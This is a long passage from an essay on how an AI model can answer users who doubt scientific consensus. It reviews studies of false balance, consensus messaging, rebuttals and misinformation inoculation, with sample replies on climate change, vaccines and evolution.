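Much of the concern about false balance began with *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), a study of how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. In a random sample of 636 of the 3,543 articles, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. About 53% of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the idea that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, the approach the researchers thought closest to the science. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% stressed doubts about it.

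Boykoff and Boykoff blame a professional norm more than political bias. Reporters learn to give both sides of a dispute similar attention. Earlier researchers had called this "a surrogate for validity checks", because a typical reporter has neither the time nor the training to find out who is right. An assistant has less excuse, since it can usually summarise the research or look it up.

The study has a flaw that matters for assistants too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, points out that the researchers also scored how newspapers covered what governments should do, and treated the need for "mandatory and immediate action" as part of the scientific consensus. What governments should do is partly a question of values, and newspapers were right to report more than one answer. The objection doesn't affect the percentages above, which concern only the cause of the warming.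 Counting articles also can't show what readers took from them, and an earlier post, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), says surveys had repeatedly found that the American public accepted the scientific view anyway.

### What readers conclude

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested the effect of giving both sides of the claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles: one with claims for and against a link, one with only the claims against, one with only the claims for, and one on an unrelated subject. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. In a statistical analysis, the belief that experts were divided accounted for the connection between reading the balanced article and being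 less certain. This kind of analysis can't prove which belief came first, but the result fits the idea that readers take a two-sided article as a sign that experts disagree.

Those readers had little else to go on. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, ran a harder test by telling everyone how many experts held each view. In one experiment, 402 Americans recruited online each saw one statement and how a panel of leading economists had judged it. The economists largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% rejected it. They were split on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

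Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side, labelled as such. When the economists were split, the comments made little difference. When the economists largely agreed, participants who read the comments perceived much less agreement than those who saw only the percentages, and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. This happened even though one of the two dissenting comments on those statements conceded, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

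Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews. All participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film, and some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. The excerpts made people worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was modest in the first two experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59), where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could hardly skip it. Koehler suspects the effect is stronger in ordinary news, where quotations usually get more attention than statistics. These results may not apply to vaccines, though, because the experiments were about films and economics, and few participants would have had strong opinions to begin with.

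One reason two quotations can sway people who know the exact count may be that people find it hard to discount an example even when they know how someone picked it. Koehler cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a prison guard. They knew the interviewer had chosen the guard for being unusually cruel, and still thought worse of prison guards in general. Two opposing comments may also lead readers to sort opinion into two camps and judge the split as more even than it is, or the disagreement may leave them unsure of everything. Koehler's experiments don't separate these explanations.

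### Stating the weight of evidence

The usual remedy is to add a weight-of-evidence statement. Koehler reports, for example, that the BBC's governing body recommended establishing where the weight of scientific agreement lies and making that clear to audiences.

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change in which reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement. This happened even when a mainstream view accompanied it, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But the estimates did not drop among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such statements can protect a consensus while still "allowing for fringe voices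 to be heard".

Koehler's results look less hopeful, but the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement repairs the harm from a contrarian view, while Koehler tested whether adding opposing quotations does harm when readers already have the exact figures, and found that it did. So an assistant that includes a dissenting view should state the weight of evidence, but it may do better to leave out a dissenter nobody asked about. The wording of the statement also matters, since Koehler notes earlier work in which vague statements, such as that an expert held the minority view, only partly corrected the impression of a split.

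Showing more speakers on one side is a poor way to convey the weight of evidence. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), an experiment with 320 undergraduates, was among the studies suggesting that balanced reports can make people less willing to vaccinate. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch looked for ways to prevent this in three experiments with 887 people, nearly all German students (*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, 2020). Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and then watched a mock television debate about its vaccine. Some debates had three guests on each side, and others had five defenders of the vaccine against one opponent.

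The debates made people think worse of the vaccine, and the five-to-one line-up didn't reliably reduce the damage, even in the third experiment, in which all the guests spoke. Koehler had suggested that showing comments in proportion to expert opinion might stop people from imagining an even split. This result counts against that idea, although the researchers kept the total number of arguments the same.

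Having participants read a short explanation of false balance before the debate did help. With other factors set aside, it accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how far people's views changed, though in the third experiment it had no detectable effect on general attitudes to the vaccine. Having a defender answer the opponent accounted for 6% to 15%. Neither measure fully undid the damage. The explanation didn't tell viewers whether the debate itself was falsely balanced, which may be why it did so little. An assistant can instead tell the user how much support each position has.

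### Consensus messaging

Some researchers think that telling people about expert agreement can do more than correct a misleading article. They call this *consensus messaging*, and the best-known message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. According to the *Consensus Handbook*, a guide by supporters of the method, the public's average estimate is about 67%, and only 13% of Americans know that the figure is above 90%.

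The *gateway belief model* describes how the message should work:

1. People learn how many experts agree, and raise their estimate of the consensus.
2. The higher estimate makes them more likely to believe that climate change is real and human-caused, and to worry about it.
3. Those beliefs and worries make them more likely to support public action.

The model treats people's estimate of expert agreement as the "gateway" to their other beliefs. If the model is right, lowering that estimate should weaken those beliefs. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a reanalysis of two American experiments in which people saw misinformation about the consensus, including a bogus petition suggesting that thousands of scientists rejected human-caused warming. The misinformation lowered their estimates of agreement, along with their worry and their support for climate policy.

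Većkalov and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of the message itself, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media, and randomly gave them the 97% message, a longer version of it, or a control text. The effects below are for the 97% message, in standard deviations. The last column estimates how many times the person who read the message would score higher in 1,000 random pairs of one person who read it and one who didn't. With no effect, the count would be about 500. The conversion is rough because it assumes bell-shaped scores.

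| Outcome | Effect | Reader scores higher, per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 630 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.10 | 528 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 517 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 514 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 506 |

The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believe, but had little effect on people's own beliefs. The researchers found weak evidence that it had no effect on support for action.

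The gateway model would produce roughly this pattern if each step had a weak effect, because the effects multiply. If each change is a fifth of the one before, a change of 0.47 in estimated agreement becomes about 0.09 in belief and 0.02 in support. The numbers fit, but that doesn't show that the steps happen in this order. Većkalov and colleagues say their experiment can't test the model, because they didn't measure all the beliefs beforehand. Their participants also started with an average estimate of 85%, so there was less to correct than the *Consensus Handbook*'s figures suggest.

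In *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues describe a trial in the Czech Republic. They first surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or meant to be. When they asked 2,101 members of the public to guess these figures, the most common answer to each was 50%. In March 2021 they showed a random half of this public group three charts of the doctors' answers, then followed the whole group until November.

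Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts estimated doctors' support to be only 5 or 6 percentage points higher than the control group did, although the true figures were about 30 points above the average guess. The share of them who intended to get vaccinated was only about 3 points higher, but over nine months they remained more likely to report having had a dose. The message may have changed behaviour because the decision was personal, the vaccine was new and people tend to trust doctors. Support for climate policy depends much more on politics and who pays.

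The evidence is thinner for childhood vaccines. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, compared a control group with Americans who read about medical scientists' agreement. The researchers report that average belief in a link between vaccines and autism was 2.15 among those who read the message and 3.07 in the control group, with higher scores meaning stronger belief. The control group had only 43 people, so the true difference could be a good deal smaller or larger.

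None of these trials covered evolution, and the message may have less effect there. In the 27-country test, it most improved the estimates of people who had been furthest off and hadn't heard it before. A user who rejects evolution for religious reasons may already know that nearly all biologists accept it.

### Objections to citing the consensus

Critics say the effects are too small to matter, and the effects on personal beliefs about climate are small. Two earlier meta-analyses cited by Većkalov and colleagues put them at about 0.09 to 0.12. Supporters answer that a one-sentence message costs almost nothing to send and can reach millions of people. An assistant has a better reason to use it. If a user asks whether scientists agree, the percentage is part of the correct answer, whether or not it changes the user's mind.

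A more troubling complaint is that "97% of scientists agree" is an argument from authority. Anyone who cites it is asking people to defer without giving them a reason, and someone who already suspects scientists of following the money may take near-unanimity as a sign of collusion. David Rapp replies, according to Northwestern University, that people often lack the time or skills to assess the evidence themselves. That is true, but a user can't tell from a percentage whether the agreement rests on independent lines of research. The assistant should add at least one reason why scientists agree, which will probably matter more than the number to a user who distrusts them.

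The 27-country test found no sign that citing scientists provokes *reactance* in conservatives, meaning the tendency to resist when one feels pushed. Such a reaction would have done harm where the information was most needed. People on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, apparently because they had started lower. This is only partly reassuring, because someone can accept that 97% of scientists hold a view and still think they are all wrong. The participants were also reading a survey page, whereas an assistant often has to contradict something the user has just said.

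### Proportion in a reply

All of these experiments used articles, debates or survey pages, so applying their results to a chat takes some guesswork. A chat does help the assistant in one way, because the user has usually stated the minority view already. The assistant doesn't need to repeat it, and its weight-of-evidence statement comes after the view, as in Imundo and Rapp's experiments.

The assistant should mention a dissenting view if the user has raised it, has asked who disagrees, or is likely to run into it, as a parent who opens the CDC's page on autism will. If someone only asks how vaccines work, the assistant has no reason to bring up the claim that vaccines cause autism.

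An assistant should start with the answer mainly because the user asked a question. The evidence that order affects readers is slight. Koehler found that estimates of agreement didn't depend on whether people saw the percentages before or after the comments, or on which comment came first, though people were somewhat more willing to base policy on the experts' view when the agreeing comment came first (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale).

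The assistant can usually cover the dissenting view in a sentence or two, including how few experts hold it and what is wrong with it. The five-to-one debates showed that giving the mainstream view more space can't replace stating those two points. The assistant should also avoid repeating the false claim. *‘Fuel to the fire’*, an article from the Australian National University, reports that climate-sceptic claims seemed truer to people when repeated, even to those who were highly concerned about climate change.

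The 97% figure covers only whether humans are causing global warming, not how bad the warming will be or what to do about it. Većkalov and colleagues tested a longer message that included a second figure, that 88% of the climate experts in one survey called climate change a crisis, but adding it did not further increase belief, worry or support for action. Where no good survey exists, the assistant should describe the research and not make up a number.

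On contested questions, such as carbon taxes or school vaccination rules, an assistant can still give the balanced account that its developer may want.

Suppose a user writes, "Are humans really causing climate change? I keep hearing it isn't settled." A falsely balanced reply might read:

> Climate change is a complex topic, and there are strong views on both sides. Many scientists believe that human activity, especially burning fossil fuels, is the main cause of recent warming. Other scientists argue that natural factors, such as changes in the Sun, could explain it. Both sides point to data, and the debate continues. You may want to read a range of sources and decide for yourself.

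In proportion, it might read:

> Yes. Humans are causing the present warming, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, and about 97% of climate scientists agree. A few think natural changes such as the Sun's output could explain it, but satellites have measured the Sun since the late 1970s, and it hasn't grown brighter as the Earth has warmed. Some things aren't settled, including exactly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will bring. How fast to cut emissions is a separate question, because the answer also depends on what people value.

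Most of the first reply isn't clearly false. But "many scientists" would be true of 40% as well as the actual 97%, and "other scientists" makes the two groups sound about the same size. The second reply gives the doubters one sentence, which includes their numbers and the main problem with their explanation. It also includes what is still unsettled, which may well be what the user had heard about. If the user had asked only what causes global warming, the assistant could leave out the sentence about the Sun.

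## Rebuttal and inoculation: answering the claim and exposing the technique

Telling users how many experts disagree with them doesn't answer their argument, and many users have one. Suppose a parent writes, "I'm not giving my daughter the MMR vaccine until someone proves it's 100% safe." A topic rebuttal gives facts about the vaccine:

> The MMR vaccine has a very good safety record. Fever and a mild rash are fairly common afterwards, but a severe allergic reaction follows only about one dose in a million. Measles is far more dangerous, killing one to three of every thousand children who catch it.

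A technique rebuttal looks at the demand instead:

> Nobody can prove that any medicine is 100% safe, even aspirin. If we waited for that proof, we would have to give up every treatment we have. But studies can show whether your daughter is safer with the vaccine or without it.

The first reply never explains what is wrong with asking for 100%, so the parent can answer, "So you admit it isn't completely safe." The second explains that but leaves out whether the vaccine is any good, and showing that an argument against a vaccine is bad doesn't show that the vaccine is safe.

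### Testing the two kinds of rebuttal

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) compared the two kinds of rebuttal in six online experiments with 1,773 people. In the first, 112 students at a German university listened to a mock radio show. The other five used written debates. Two of these drew on the general German public (164 and 201 people), two on Americans recruited online (227 and 921), and the last, which was about climate change, had 148 participants.

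All participants first heard or read a science denier's argument. In the vaccine experiments, the denier attacked the vaccine against dysomeria, an invented disease that Schmid's team also used in its mock television debates. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no reply, a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, or both rebuttals. Participants reported their attitudes and intentions before and after.

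The denier lowered attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations and intentions by 0.21 across all conditions. The table shows how much of this damage each kind of reply prevented, also in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any rebuttal against no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal against no topic rebuttal | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal against no technique rebuttal | 0.31 | 0.31 |
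| Both kinds against only one | 0.14 (may be zero) | 0.09 (may be zero) |

The two middle rows understate the effect of a single rebuttal. The figure for technique rebuttal averages its effect compared with no response and its effect when added to a factual rebuttal. If adding a second kind of rebuttal does almost nothing, as the bottom row suggests, then either kind used alone must have about twice the effect listed for it. For intentions, that is roughly 0.6, close to the 0.57 in the top row.

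Answering helped a good deal, and how the advocate answered made little difference. Schmid and Betsch found no clear benefit from combining the two approaches, though they can't exclude a small one. An assistant still has reason to combine them, because each leaves out something the parent needs to know. Doing so usually takes only an extra sentence.

Rebuttal did not fully repair the harm. Even when an advocate replied, people in five of the six experiments usually left the debate with worse attitudes or intentions than they had started with. In the climate experiment, the denier had no detectable effect on people's intentions, so there was no measurable harm for a rebuttal to reduce. Their attitudes did worsen, and only the technique rebuttal clearly helped with that.

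The experiments also don't show how long the benefit lasts. Schmid and Betsch questioned one group again after a week but abandoned the analysis because the people who dropped out differed between conditions in how strongly the denier had affected them. They didn't find out why technique rebuttals work, either. They had expected the rebuttals to make the denier seem less persuasive or to make people more aware of persuasion tactics, but neither explanation held up.

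### The five techniques

Technique rebuttals need a list of techniques, and the usual one is FLICC: fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry picking and conspiracy theories. In slides for a summer school, Schmid (2023) takes the same five, under slightly different names, from a 2009 article by Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee. One of Schmid's examples of false logic is an attack on the speaker, in which an opponent dismisses Schmid's claims about health communication because Schmid is young and wants a career.

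| Technique | Example | Does "just a theory" use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake experts | A petition against climate science whose signers mostly never studied the climate | Not by itself, though a list of doubting scientists often comes with it |
| Logical fallacies | "The climate changed before there were people, so people can't be changing it now" | Yes. The word "theory" changes its meaning partway through |
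| Impossible expectations | "Prove it's 100% safe" | Often. The user may want evolution to become a proven fact before anyone teaches it as true |
| Cherry picking | Citing a few worrying figures from a large study that found no increased risk | Not by itself, though creationists did this when they quoted Gould on gaps in the fossil record |
| Conspiracy theories | "Doctors know vaccines cause autism and hide it" | No, but it may come up once the user hears how many biologists disagree |

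On its own, the phrase "just a theory" therefore rests on a logical fallacy, and often reflects an impossible expectation as well. An assistant that responds with a lecture on fake experts is rebutting a claim the user hasn't made.

Schmid and Betsch recommend training in technique rebuttal partly because it saves work. They sort arguments against vaccination into five topics (the threat of disease, alternatives, effectiveness, trust and safety), and a denier can use any of the five techniques on each topic. A speaker who rebuts only the techniques can prepare five answers instead of 25, and can reuse them for climate change. This matters less to an assistant, which can immediately produce facts on any of these topics.

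Another weakness of the list is that honest arguments can look like items on it, which matters more in a chat than on a stage. Barry Marshall would have seemed to be cherry picking when he set his own results against thirty years of agreement about stomach ulcers. Someone who said in 1970 that the tobacco companies had conspired to create doubt had a conspiracy theory that was true. An assistant can use a label from the list to decide what to check, but to rebut the argument it still has to show where the argument goes wrong.

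### Backfire, and the order of fact and myth

Some science communicators have avoided correcting people for fear of a *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens people's belief in the false claim. Schmid and Betsch describe earlier studies that found this effect when vaccine myths were corrected for people who already distrusted vaccines, and when climate myths were corrected for American conservatives. They looked for the effect in their own experiments and instead found that both groups benefited more from rebuttals than other people did. Among participants with little confidence in vaccines, either kind of rebuttal preserved 14 or 15 points of intention to vaccinate on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 among the confident. These subgroup analyses were exploratory, and people with little confidence also had more to regain, because the denier had swayed them more.

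Other research is mostly consistent with this. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* did not reproduce two versions of the backfire effect, one in which repeating a myth reinforces it and one triggered by frightening messages. However, few participants were sceptical of childhood vaccines, so the result is less informative about sceptics. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of responses to health misinformation, cites two earlier reviews that found no risk of backfire.

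Average results can hide interventions that backfire. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* quotes the researcher Stasielowicz, who found that results varied widely between studies and that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs. An assistant shouldn't avoid correcting a user for fear of backfire, but it can't assume that every correction is harmless.

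Whether a correction should come before or after the myth may depend on the kind of correction. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* describes earlier research in which technique rebuttals worked equally well before and after the misinformation, but factual corrections failed when the misinformation came afterwards, because the two cancelled out. In a chat, the user has already made the claim, which suits a factual correction. But the user may well see the same claim again after the correction, which is probably the best practical reason for an assistant to include a sentence on technique.

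Repeating a false claim can make it seem truer, but the studies that looked for a backfire effect and didn't find one suggest that an assistant does little harm by mentioning the claim once to correct it.

### McGuire's vaccine for the mind

Inoculation aims to prepare people for a misleading argument before they encounter it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s while studying *cultural truisms*, beliefs so widely shared that people never have to defend them, such as that it is good to brush your teeth after every meal. McGuire compared someone with such a belief to a person raised in a germ-free room, who looks healthy but has no resistance. In his experiments, people who read weak attacks on a truism along with refutations resisted a later attack better than people who read only arguments in its favour.

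An inoculation has two parts, a warning and a refuted example, or "weakened dose". *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that people also use "prebunking" loosely for warnings and labels that refute nothing.

Two studies from 2017 show the difference between inoculating with facts and inoculating against a technique. Both used a petition that claims thousands of scientists reject human-caused warming. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, by Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, measured 2,167 Americans' estimates of scientific agreement. Telling people about the 97% consensus raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points, while showing them the petition lowered them by about 9. When people saw both, the gain almost disappeared.

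Some participants also got a warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided, and they kept about 6 of the 20 points. Others got the warning plus facts about the petition, including that fewer than 1% of the signers had a background in climate science and that some names were obviously fake, and they kept about 13. The detailed version worked better, but it protected people against one particular petition. It also protected their estimates of what scientists think, which the 27-country test showed are only weakly connected to people's own beliefs.

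In one of the experiments in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker inoculated participants against the technique by teaching them how the tobacco industry had used fake experts in its advertising. The participants then saw the climate petition. Without this preparation, the petition made supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans are warming the planet. The preparation removed that effect, even though its example came from a different subject.

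This kind of transfer is the main attraction of the technique-based form. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, who found that inoculation also gave some protection against arguments it hadn't mentioned. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports an experiment that used this form. Iles and colleagues explained five common features of misinformation to some of 854 women, then showed participants false claims about breast cancer screening. The claims did less damage to the attitudes and intentions of the women who had read the explanation.

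### Inoculation by advertisement

A technique-based message can be the same for everybody, so researchers have tried delivering it to millions of people as advertising. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos about manipulation techniques and tested the approach in the ad slot before YouTube videos. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* puts the number of viewers at about 5.4 million. Within 24 hours, some of them answered a quiz question asking them to spot the technique. Viewers did about 5% to 10% better than a control group, according to van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*.

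The newer study took place on Instagram, where a 19-second advertisement warned British users aged 18 to 34 about emotional manipulation. The advertisement used an invented headline linking yoga to a terrifying cancer as the weakened dose. In a later poll, 60% of treated users recognised emotional manipulation in another made-up headline, compared with 38% of controls. Five months later, the gap was still about 22 percentage points.

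Those numbers are big for a 19-second film, but there are good reasons to discount them. Only about 1% of users answered the poll. Instagram didn't allow proper random assignment, and the treated group included only people who had watched at least half of the film. The poll had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the treated group did only moderately better. It also used a single, manipulative headline, so someone who had learned to call every headline manipulative would have got it right.

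Better-controlled tests have found smaller gains. Before the 2024 European elections, Google and its partners showed inoculation videos to more than 120 million YouTube users, and the platform's own surveys found an average improvement of 1.53%. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports later randomised tests of the videos with nearly 20,000 people aged 45 and over. Viewers became somewhat better at telling manipulative posts from ordinary ones and at naming the tactic, by roughly 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. The 50-second videos worked more consistently than the 20-second cuts.

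### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Critics say that inoculation may teach people to distrust everything. To test this, researchers have to separate *discrimination*, the ability to tell true items from false ones, from *response bias*, a general tendency to call items true or to call them false. Someone can catch more false headlines either by getting better at telling them from true ones or by calling more headlines false overall.

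Suppose a person reads 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and marks as false 60 of the false headlines and 20 of the true ones. After an inoculation, the same person marks 75 of the false headlines as false. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Correct answers out of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.1 |
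| After, with better discrimination | 75 | 10 | 165 | 2.0 |
| After, with more suspicion only | 75 | 34 | 141 | 1.1 |

The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar. It assumes that headlines vary in how false they seem, that false ones seem more false on average, and that each group follows a bell curve. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. To calculate it, one converts each percentage to a position on a standard bell curve, called z, and subtracts:

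d′ = z(false headlines called false) − z(true headlines called false)

This is 0.25 − (−0.84) before the inoculation and 0.67 − (−0.41) in the bottom row, which are both about 1.1. The person is no better at telling true headlines from false ones, only more willing to call a headline false. An experimenter who counted only the false headlines would report the same success in both cases.

The harm grows when most headlines are true, as they are in most of the news people see. If 100 out of 1,000 headlines were false, the person in the example would make 220 mistakes before the inoculation, 115 if it made them better at telling true from false, and 331 if it only made them more suspicious. Nearly all of those 331 mistakes would be true stories wrongly rejected. People may not need the extra suspicion. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from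 more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries and found that people could generally tell true news from false, and that when they erred, they tended to be too doubtful.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this kind of analysis to five earlier studies of two inoculation games. In *Bad News*, the better known of the two, players gain followers by spreading misinformation and learn six techniques as they do so. Where the true and false items were comparable, players rated everything as less reliable after the games but were no better at telling true from false.

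In one data set from the reanalysis, the 1,002 participants in India did become noticeably better at telling true headlines from false ones. But they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the procedure with 150 people of Indian nationality, switching the order of the sets for half of them, and found no improvement in telling true headlines from false ones. Four other teams replicated an early *Bad News* experiment, and *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that the game made players more suspicious but had little if any effect on their ability to tell true from false.

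Supporters answered with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford found the analysis impressive but noted that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. They may therefore share a fault, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot.

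Another meta-analysis reached the opposite conclusion. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Overall, inoculation and media-literacy training didn't change people's ability to tell true from false, but made them more inclined to call things false. Paying people for correct answers did improve that ability.

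Some of the other evidence on each side is weaker than it looks. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a widely cited 2023 meta-analysis, found that inoculation modestly improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information. But Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, list serious errors in it, such as the use of at least 11 studies that didn't belong in its analysis of how credible people find misinformation. Among the critics, Stafford cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues as a second demonstration that inoculation makes people suspicious. But according to *From emergence to amplification*, that study tested fact-checking, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation,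 which may well make people suspicious but aren't quite inoculation.

The evidence against the *Bad News* game seems fairly strong, because several groups have now found the same thing. The videos have a better record, but their effects are small. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that a message about accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false claims that favour delaying climate action, without making them more likely to reject true statements. The message didn't make them better at recognising false claims that favour climate action.

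The dispute is a reason for an assistant to teach people what both good and bad evidence look like. If it warns a user about cherry picking, it can add that a review of all the studies on a question is usually a better guide than any single study. A user who learns only the warning may apply it to everything, including the assistant's own sources.

### Inoculation written by language models

A language model can write a new inoculation within seconds of a rumour appearing, much faster than a team can make a video. *Towards generalizable AI-assisted misinformation inoculation*, by Mitchell Linegar and colleagues, reports the most direct trial so far. The researchers used a model to help write prebunks of rumours about American elections and tested them on 4,293 registered voters in August 2024. People who read the prebunks believed the rumours less, and the difference lasted at least a week.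 However, the participants read fixed texts rather than talking to the model.

Other studies have tested the quality of AI-written replies more than their effect on readers. In *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date, answer posts against vaccines. Its answers were sound but generic when they asked only for a strong counter-argument. They addressed a post's concerns better when the prompt also listed them, such as side effects or rushed approval. Four people, two of them hesitant about vaccines, compared the two versions, but nobody measured whether a reply changed a reader's mind. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* notes the same gap in another system, whose makers used old COVID-19 data and never tested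 its messages on users.

Today's better models would surely write better prebunks. But a persuasive text can also make readers generally suspicious, and a trial that measures only belief in false rumours can't detect that.

### When the user already believes it

Most of this research concerns people who haven't yet adopted the false claim. A user who writes "evolution is just a theory" already has, so the assistant is usually correcting aiew rather than inoculating against it. The assistant can still inoculate in a few conversations, such as when an expectant parent asks what they are likely to hear about vaccines.

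There is reasonable evidence that corrections work after people have been exposed to misinformation. In Schmid and Betsch's experiments, the rebuttal came after the denier had spoken, and technique rebuttals have worked both before and after the misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham mention conflicting studies on whether correcting people afterwards works better than warning them beforehand, so an assistant that can only respond afterwards isn't necessarily at a disadvantage.

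But the participants in those experiments had only listened to a stranger's argument minutes earlier, usually about a disease that doesn't exist, and could drop it without admitting a mistake. A user may have held the belief for years and has just defended it. Participants with little confidence in vaccines are the closest match, and they did benefit, but they too heard a rebuttal of someone else's argument rather than their own.

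Long-held attitudes can also make people more likely to fall for misinformation, and lessons in technique may not fix this. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites research by Nahon and colleagues on statements about COVID-19 vaccines. In that research, a bias towards accepting statements against the vaccines over statements for them predicted who would fall for misinformation better than the ability to tell true from false did. Someone with this bias may learn to spot cherry picking and then find it only in studies that favour vaccines.

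Specific answers seem to work better against established beliefs than general advice. PsyPost reports that checking the details of a conspiracy claim, such as its dates and numbers, tended to work better than encouraging scepticism, and that offering another explanation of the events may also help. For a parent who saw signs of autism soon after a vaccination, the other explanation is that these signs tend to appear at the same age as children get the vaccine. Saying only that studies found no link leaves the timing unexplained. Conversations in which AI systems follow up on a person's own reasons have also reduced some false beliefs.

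Naming the technique is riskier when the user is the one who used it. Schmid and Betsch found a hint of this in their third experiment, where they changed the end of the technique rebuttal to call the denier's claims "not tenable". Participants who read it thought worse of the advocate's character than those who read the other rebuttals, and technique rebuttal had no detectable effect in that experiment. The researchers suspected the new ending was too disparaging and replaced it in the next experiment, but they never compared the two endings directly, so the wording may not have been the cause. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports that openly hostile rebuttals on social media were about as persuasive as neutral ones. However, the readers in both studies were bystanders, not the people being rebutted.

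Some FLICC labels sound more accusatory than others. "Impossible expectations" and "logical fallacies" describe an argument, and an assistant can usually explain either without using the label, as in the aspirin comparison. "Cherry picking" suggests the user did the picking, when they probably saw only the study someone else picked. It is fairer to say that this study is one of many and to describe what the others found. "Fake experts" insults people the user trusts, so the assistant should say what field the person is an expert in and why that expertise doesn't cover the question.

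"Conspiracy theory" is the hardest label to use without offence, and often the least useful. A user who says that drug companies hide bad results is right about some companies and some drugs. The assistant can agree with that and then ask whether such concealment could explain why researchers in several countries, with different funders, have reached the same conclusion about the MMR vaccine.

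## Disagreeing without condescension

A rebuttal can be correct and still talk down to the person who reads it. Take the user who wrote, "You keep talking about evolution as if it were a fact. It's just a theory. Even scientists call it that." An assistant might answer:

> This is a very common misunderstanding! In science, a "theory" is a well-tested explanation supported by a large body of evidence, not a guess. If you grew up in a religious home, this may feel unsettling, but plenty of people accept evolution and keep their faith.

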